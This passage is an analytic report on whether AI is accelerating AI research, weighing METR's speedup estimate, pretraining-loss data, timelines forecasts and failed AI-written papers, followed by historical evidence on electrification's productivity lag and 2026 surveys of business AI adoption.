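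The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would give less reason to doubt the higher estimate. At 1.4, a year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with 23 months at the higher estimate.

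METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

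Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. They cover METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration fairly well and a full doubling less well, but readers mostly have to take METR's word for the 80 percent figure.

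METR's judgment deserves some weight because it is funded by donations and many of its own staff had not expected a large acceleration. It also didn't treat the acceleration in itself as an emergency. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and that there was no lasting change in its rate. That explanation no longer fits the data once the internal models are included. Forecasters who rely on public benchmarks see frontier progress after a delay.

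### Other explanations for the speedup

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation of METR's result. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. That may have been the same one-time gain from the same training method.

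A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would fit METR's view that the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI. It would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other developers' models are included. It would fit less well with METR's judgment that AI is what keeps progress fast now, but the grounds for that judgment are redacted. After a one-time gain, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady rate, whereas a feedback loop should make it faster still.

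OpenAI has provided a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't encountered before. For a sequence of $N$ tokens, or word fragments, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

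A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is an attractive measure because, unlike a benchmark score, it stays informative after models answer nearly all of the benchmark's questions correctly.

In November, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 a year means that the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token rises by about 17 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before.

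The factor of seven is largely due to slow earlier progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. That date is close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI's test sample is also small, which raises some concern about the measurement.

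Pretraining loss also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, accounted for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and raised the same limitation.

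The loss can also change without a matching change in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while two capability indices don't. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but not that AI caused the improvement.

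### Superhuman AI researchers in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That forecast is about capability existence, and offices could still take years to change.

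Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate. They calculate that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change, AI alone has sped progress up about 1.7 times ($2^{0.8}$). This would put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then extrapolate in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
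| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Most start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or what staff say about their own productivity. Using 1.4 instead of 2 would lower the speedup due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that also matched a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

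Their model had also forecast badly just before this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. They investigated why and reached no firm conclusion. It is reasonable to change one's mind after such a surprise, but the error is also a reason to place only modest trust in the model's forecasts for next year.

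In Cotra's more dramatic extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year if AI already makes researchers ten times faster and each improvement in AI speeds them up further. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive because it simply continues the trend. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The calculation also carries over the assumption that labor can make up for scarce computing power, an assumption that matters more as research speeds up.

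Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, but this is weak support for the tenfold figure. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The size of the change is another reason for caution, since Amodei had put the overall gain at 15 to 20 percent as recently as February.

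### Papers that reviewers rejected

The strongest evidence against a fast loop comes from a study of agents given an entire research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do work worthy of a leading conference. The team's leaders included Kapoor and Narayanan, who later founded STABL. The team took the main research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its internal parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

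For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and open access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One result scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents did worse when the ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and argued from these failures that no solution of that kind existed. One reviewer called this a "proof by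 example" fallacy. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it flagged many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they rarely started over.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that members of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To guard against their own views, they published the reviews and repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, where most of the same faults recurred. Before the tests, twelve collaborators had given a median 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections had not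 seemed certain.

A bigger problem is that the models tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are well behind the frontier of December 2026. Even at the time, the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. METR's assessment did cover unreleased models.

METR's November capability update provides more recent evidence of the same pattern. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's test suite. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their performance on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially. Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference, as Newsroom America reports. Developers can easily use it where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It's harder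 to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, and both are true of choosing a new research direction.

### Does the loop need open-ended research?

A program can check the results of many AI research tasks, for example by measuring whether a change makes training faster or lowers the loss. Agents have already beaten a human record at speeding up the training of a small language model. An AI company could make rapid progress by having thousands of agents try such changes, even if none of them could write a good paper. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this will speed up narrow work such as making systems more efficient. They doubt it will lead to explosive progress, because somebody still has to decide what to measure and recognize when an approach has failed.

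If agents made 80 percent of research a hundred times faster and left the remaining 20 percent, the judgment, to people, research overall would go less than five times faster, by Amdahl's law. That would be a very large change in the pace of AI research, though far from explosive. A slow human step therefore limits the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research but doesn't make it harmless, and the limit disappears if AI learns to do that step too.

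The rejected papers suggest one way this could happen. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers can use their verdicts as a training signal, making open-ended research partly checkable. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have performed just as well.

Anthropic's evidence is compatible with the rejected papers. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues measured the ability to carry out a whole project without help. An agent that fails as an independent researcher can still save a good researcher weeks of engineering. I expect such agents to speed up AI research but still depend on human judgment for a while. The two sides disagree about how long that dependence will last.

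### What would change each side's mind

Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that its author would radically shorten their timelines if convinced of a fourfold speedup, which they thought very unlikely. A speedup of that size meant that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI models and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them. A controlled trial inside a developer could measure this much better than another survey.

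The AI Futures Project and Cotra would have reason to move their dates later if developers automated more of their research while progress stayed at its present rate. That would suggest that computing power or the length of experiments had become the limit, or that nostalgebraist was right about reinforcement learning. They should also move their dates later if new models kept failing at whole projects, because their definition of a superhuman AI researcher includes the judgment that the agents lacked.

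The obvious test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view is their own experiment, which they plan to repeat regularly with newer models and better software. If agents produced papers that the original authors would accept, that would remove the bottleneck Kapoor and Narayanan identified, and they would have to argue that limits on computing power or real-world data would slow the loop instead. Their view should also lose support if AI-driven progress at Anthropic kept accelerating while its agents still failed such tests. That would mean open-ended research is not a necessary part of the loop, a possibility that Kirgis and colleagues leave open.

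Outsiders can run the research tests themselves once a model is public, but they need a company's cooperation to measure how much AI is speeding up research inside it. Surveys of how many firms use AI will not show this speedup.

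## How long did earlier technologies take to spread and raise output?

When an effect of AI depends on wide use, forecasters usually estimate how long that will take from the record of earlier technologies. The best-known case is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. By David's account, about forty years passed between the first central power stations and a surge in factory productivity, largely because manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity.

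### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran under the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the whole network turned from morning to night no matter how few machines were in use, and that one broken shaft could stop the factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

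Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and motors were driving factory machinery a year later. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as it had before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while the others ran, and they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so using less coal cut those costs by less than 1 percent.

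The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load. But it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that belts had filled. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. To get the full benefit, a firm needed a new single-story building, which could have a lighter structure because it no longer had to support the shafts.

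| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Typical use of motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | Turning old line shafts, some group drive |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | Group drive |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | Group drive, some unit drive |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | Unit drive in new factories |

Output per hour grew by little more than 1 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, and by more than 5 percent a year over the next decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labor and capital) rose similarly, from less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades to more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few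 separate inventions.

### Why the surge came in the 1920s

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. Owners had no good reason to scrap them, and those who added motors to an existing plant got only some of electricity's benefits. Power also became much cheaper after about 1914, when utilities built large stations and connected them across whole regions. They could do this partly because they had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise money through regional holding companies. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants.

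Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge, however. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong new reason to use less labor. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that economic historians credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. A forecaster who treats the whole surge as a delayed effect of electricity overstates that effect by a factor of two to four.

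### Early gains near cheap power

The forty-year delay may also partly reflect the use of national averages. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. It examines whether the gap in productivity growth between industries that needed a lot of power and those that needed little was wider in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant. By 1900, a nearby plant had raised labor productivity in a power-intensive industry by 4 percent relative to one that used little power. By 1920, the difference was about 11 percent.

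When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, the productivity gains from electricity did not appear until 1930. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, and that the main obstacle was the price or absence of power rather than the need to reorganize. Factories near hydropower did reorganize, but they began within about ten years.

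"Quickly" here means within a decade, since the census data come at ten-year intervals. The main results also rely on a 1912 map of power plants, although the gains appear in 1900. When the team instead used a list of plants that already existed in 1900, the results were much noisier, but they still found gains by 1920. So the evidence is stronger for gains by 1920 than for gains by 1900.

Damron used state reports to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills that used electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that switched increased their output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not, and mills that relied entirely on electricity were more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. This supports David's point about reorganization. The supply of electricity also mattered. In other industries, factories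 within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were factories owned by corporations, which had more capital.

A gain of 10 percent per mill is far too small to explain the rise in output per hour in the 1920s. The electric share of factory drive rose by about 28 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If output per hour had risen by 10 percent wherever electricity replaced another source of power, the national figure would have risen by about 3 percent, but it rose by 72 percent. This rough calculation leaves out factories that already had electricity and moved from group drive to unit drive, where David and Wright would expect much of the benefit.

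The forty years therefore included several delays. Engineers had to develop better motors and settle on alternating current, utilities had to extend their lines, and owners had to replace old buildings. Some users switched early, including a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that ran on electric motors from 1894, about 25 years before the national surge. The national average would have been a very poor guide to when the first factory would run on electricity.

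### The S-shaped curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gave this pattern its classic economic treatment. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that farmers in different parts of the United States planted with hybrid seed:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

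Here $P(t)$ is the share at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that use eventually approaches, $t_0$ is the date at which use reaches half the ceiling, and $b$ is the steepness. Use reaches 10 percent of the ceiling when $b(t-t_0) = -\ln 9$ and 90 percent when $b(t-t_0) = \ln 9$. The time between those two points is therefore

$$t_{90} - t_{10} = \frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.4}{b}$$

and anyone who knows this time can calculate the steepness. Iowa's farmers went from about 10 percent to 90 percent in roughly four years, which makes $b$ about 1.1. For electric drive in factories, the shares for 1909 and 1929 give a $b$ of about 0.12 if the ceiling was 100 percent, so the same stretch would take around 37 years.

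The steepness of an adoption curve doesn't determine when adoption starts or where it levels off. Good corn hybrids reached the South more than ten years after the Corn Belt because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. Once the seed was available, how fast farmers adopted it depended largely on how much they gained by switching.

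The logistic curve describes this process but doesn't explain it. As Griliches later noted, time is "essentially exogenous" in the model, so use rises because years pass, not because the seed gets better or cheaper. A curve fitted to early data can also overestimate later use. One drawn through 5 percent in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909 predicts that electric motors would supply 68 percent of factory drive in 1919 and 93 percent in 1929. The actual shares were just over 50 percent and 78 percent.

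### Steam, computers and the rest of the world

Steam took even longer to raise output. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's improved engine. A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use and that prompts further inventions. Steam reached its potential only when high-pressure engines, which were far better than Watt's, spread after 1850. Much of the delay therefore came from the time it took to develop better engines rather than to adopt existing ones. Estimates of AI's diffusion lag have the same problem, because they depend on whether the count starts with the first chatbots or with the first model that could do the work in question.

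Computers provided a test of David's argument. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that economists in 1990 were about as far from the invention of the microprocessor as observers in 1900 had been from that of the light bulb, so it was too early to expect much. Growth in output per hour in American private business then rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1990 and 1995 to about 2.5 percent a year between 1995 and 1998. This supported David's analogy, which he had published before the increase. But the faster growth lasted only about a decade, whereas the surge of the 1920s, according to David and Wright, began a high-growth era that continued into the 1970s.

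Steam took roughly a hundred years to go from a famous invention to a large effect on productivity, electricity about forty, and computers about twenty-five. The lag may be getting shorter, but there are only three cases, and historians chose the start and end points after the fact.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. This lag ends when a country adopts the technology, whereas David's forty years end when productivity rises in a single country that adopted early.

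In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri distinguished when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively it was used. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed for adoption lags but widened for intensity of use. The widening gap helps explain why incomes diverged in the twentieth century even though new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner. If AI follows this pattern, it could be available nearly everywhere within months and still affect countries very differently, because some would use it more intensively than others.

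### Why measured productivity can dip first

Reorganizing a business takes time and money, and national statistics mostly omit what it creates. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, models this. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they also invest in new procedures, training and software. Statisticians count the workers who do this but not most of what they create, so productivity appears lower than it is. Later the investment raises output, and because statisticians never counted it as capital, they attribute the extra output to productivity growth. Measured productivity dips, or at least lags, and then rises steeply, in the shape of a J.

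Suppose a firm has 100 workers who together produce \$10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business. Sales fall to \$9 million a year, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth what it costs, the firm is also creating \$1 million a year of unrecorded value, and its true productivity hasn't changed. In the third year everyone returns to making goods and sales rise to \$11.5 million, so measured productivity rises by 28 percent. Two fifths of that rise reverses the earlier fall, and part of the rest is a return on the \$2 million the firm invested in the redesign.

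Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software. After they included the missing investment, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from weak productivity figures that a technology has failed. But a useless technology on which firms waste a lot of effort produces the same early dip, so the J-curve is easy to misuse. Anyone who applies it to AI should be able to point to the investment itself, such as spending on training and redesigning work, or to early adopters whose productivity is already rising after the dip.

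### How much of this applies to AI?

How far the electrical lag carries over to AI depends on what caused it. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that the main obstacle was the supply of cheap power, the analogy is weak. A factory 100 kilometers from a dam had to wait for someone to build a transmission line. An office that wants to use a new AI model already has computers and an internet connection, and the model's supplier can deliver it to every customer on the same day. A shortage of computing power could still limit use, but the office's distance from the source hardly matters.

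If David is right that the main obstacle was redesigning factories, more of the lag should carry over to AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot without changing its procedures is like a mill owner who attached a motor to the old line shaft. The company saves some time on some tasks, but approvals, handovers and checks take as long as before. To gain more, it has to change who does what, which takes investment and negotiation even when the software costs little. Damron's evidence on mills suggests that partial adoption can still be worthwhile, though less so than a complete conversion.

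David thought computers might even be worse than dynamos in one respect. Factory buildings wear out, and an owner who had to replace one could redesign it. A company can keep its records and working habits indefinitely, and the same is true of the procedures AI would have to replace. Competition from new firms could force the change instead, since a startup has no old procedures to protect.

Regulation also affected the spread of electricity, and it could slow or speed the spread of AI. Town governments hampered the electric utilities, and power spread faster once the utilities got around them. Legislators could quickly change the rules that reserve certain decisions in hospitals, banks and courts for people, but we can't predict from the history of electricity whether they will.

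The most important difference may be that AI can do some of the work of installing itself. Electrification required factory architects and electrical engineers with experience from earlier sites, who were scarce at first. An AI model can write the code that connects it to a company's systems, train the staff and propose a new workflow, which would ease the shortage of experts. Earlier technologies offer no basis for estimating the size of this effect, because none could help install itself. AI can't give itself legal approval or persuade a department to accept being closed, so those steps would probably become the slowest part of adoption.

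These differences suggest a shorter lag than electricity's, at least for work that people do on computers, but they don't justify a lag near zero. Computers were also a product that firms could buy in a shop and plug into an existing socket, yet their effect on productivity still took about a quarter of a century. For work that needs new buildings, machinery or legislation, the older cases remain a reasonable starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, but they call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. That level of confidence seems appropriate for an estimate based on so few precedents.

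### The technologies missing from the sample

The historical sample also consists almost entirely of successes. Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* describes hybrid corn as a story every economist knows, and the seed eventually took over nearly all of the Corn Belt. Seeds that farmers tried and abandoned have no comparably famous adoption curves. History can therefore show how long successful technologies took to transform the economy, but not how likely a promising new one is to do so. Forecasters who apply electricity's curve to AI are assuming that AI will be as important as electricity.

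Selection also distorts the lags, because technologies that spread slowly or not at all can be missing from the data. If five of ten inventions take 20 years to spread, three take 60 and two never do, a historian writing 40 years later will find only the first five and report a lag of 20 years. This makes recent technologies seem faster than they are. In data that end in 2003, for example, a technology invented in 1980 can't have a lag longer than 23 years, because countries that adopted it later aren't in the sample. Some of the speedup that Comin and Hobijn found could come from this, unless their method fully corrects for it.

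Selection bias can also make the lag seem too long. Economists study electricity and computers partly because their slow effect on productivity was a puzzle. A technology that spread fast and raised productivity at once would have attracted less attention. The label "general-purpose technology" reinforces this bias because economists reserve it for inventions that need many complementary changes, though David and Wright worried that colleagues were applying it too freely, to everything from waterwheels to lasers. If AI needs fewer complementary changes than electricity did, it may be better to compare it with technologies that these studies seldom cover.

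## How widely and how deeply does industry use AI?

Published estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. They differ mostly because the surveys question different people and define use differently, so a forecaster could support almost any diffusion lag by choosing the right survey. Estimates of how deeply businesses use AI agree more closely. They show that AI helps with a small share of working hours, and most firms report that it has barely changed their output or staffing.

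### Why adoption figures differ

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks to a representative sample of American employers. In the round covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent said they had used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page the consultancy Kent Applied built on Census data. Most American employers are small, and a shop with three employees counts as one business, the same as a national bank.

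Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-paying software, looks for payments to AI suppliers in its customers' transactions. More than half of these customers paid for AI in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the share at 55.9 percent.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The highest figure, nearly nine in ten, comes from the online survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

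| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Kent Applied | American employers of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, September–October 2026 |
| Ramp's index, from Benaich | American businesses that use Ramp | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, through their executives | Current use of any technology on a list | 69%, November 2025–January 2026 |
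| McKinsey | Organizations in 97 countries, through people who work there | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

The owner of a three-person bakery might have used a free chatbot to write a menu a month ago and expect to do so again. The Census Bureau would not count the bakery as an AI user, because its question covers only the past two weeks, and neither would Ramp, because the bakery paid nothing. The executives' survey would probably count it. A law firm that pays for a chatbot nobody opens would count as a user for Ramp but not for the Census Bureau.

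The executives' survey also has a long list of AI technologies, including machine learning for data processing, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a firm counts as using AI if it uses any of them. *Firm Data on AI* reports that only 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text. McKinsey's respondents work for organizations much larger than the typical employer. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36 percent of them are at organizations with more than \$1 billion in annual revenue, where use by a single department is enough for a respondent to answer yes.

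These differences persist when the country and the date are the same. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, by the Census Bureau's count, while about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 78 percent of American executives said their firms used AI.

Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put AI adoption in March at 50.4 percent, against a government estimate of 18.9 percent. Ramp argues that its figures are better than surveys because they record what businesses actually do. Payments are harder to misremember than use, but Ramp's customers chose a newer kind of financial software and presumably adopt other software early too. The Census survey is the best source for the share of all American firms that use AI, though it probably misses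 some casual use that the person answering doesn't know about.

Even the Census series has breaks. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded tasks like drafting emails. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that measured adoption rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau broadened the question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found a second change in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The 24.6 percent figure is the last one before this change, so a sudden move in later rounds may reflect confusion about the name.

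Trends within one source and one question wording are easier to trust than levels. The Census figure rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in about eleven months. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent between early 2025 and the following winter. Ramp's figure has stopped rising. TechInformed reported it at 56 percent in July, about the same as in September, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* acknowledges that adoption slowed. Ramp's data don't yet support the claim in its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published when it relaunched its index, that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%".

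Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption six months ahead, so forecasters can now get a decent estimate of how widely AI will be used by surveying them. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 percent of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. TechInformed reports a similar result from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026. Firms' expectations in 2023 had been much too high.

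### Minutes saved in a working week

Most people who use AI at work don't use it for long. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Twenty-eight percent never used AI at work, 41 percent used it for up to an hour a week, and 7 percent used it for more than five. But use is rising quickly. British executives' average rose from 0.9 hours a week to 1.4 in less than a year. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, slightly more than the executives.

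The best 2026 estimate of the share of work hours in which people use AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI use among Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey asks people how many days they used AI for their job in the past week and roughly how long they used it on those days. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and workers used it during 6.3 percent of all work hours. That share was 4.1 percent in late 2024.

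Workers' estimates of the time AI saved them also rose, from 1.6 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent. That is about 21 minutes saved per hour of AI use, compared with 23 minutes in late 2024. The total has therefore grown because people use AI more, with no sign that each hour of use saves more time. This is surprising given how much the models improved over this period. People may have started using AI for tasks where it helps less, or the estimates may be too rough to show an improvement. METR's 2025 trial with developers showed that self-reports like these need caution.

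Gallup uses a looser definition of a user. Tom's Hardware reports that half of American employees used AI at work in the first quarter of 2026, and 28 percent used it frequently. In the third quarter, Gallup found that 53 percent used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, so more than two thirds of users didn't use it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* similarly finds that only a quarter of generative AI users, at work or at home, use it daily.

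AI use is also limited within occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, according to a summary by the research organization Equitable Growth (2026). But in only 40 percent of occupations, a majority of workers used it, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by most of the people who performed them. Nearly everyone in some computing jobs uses AI, but for different parts of their work.

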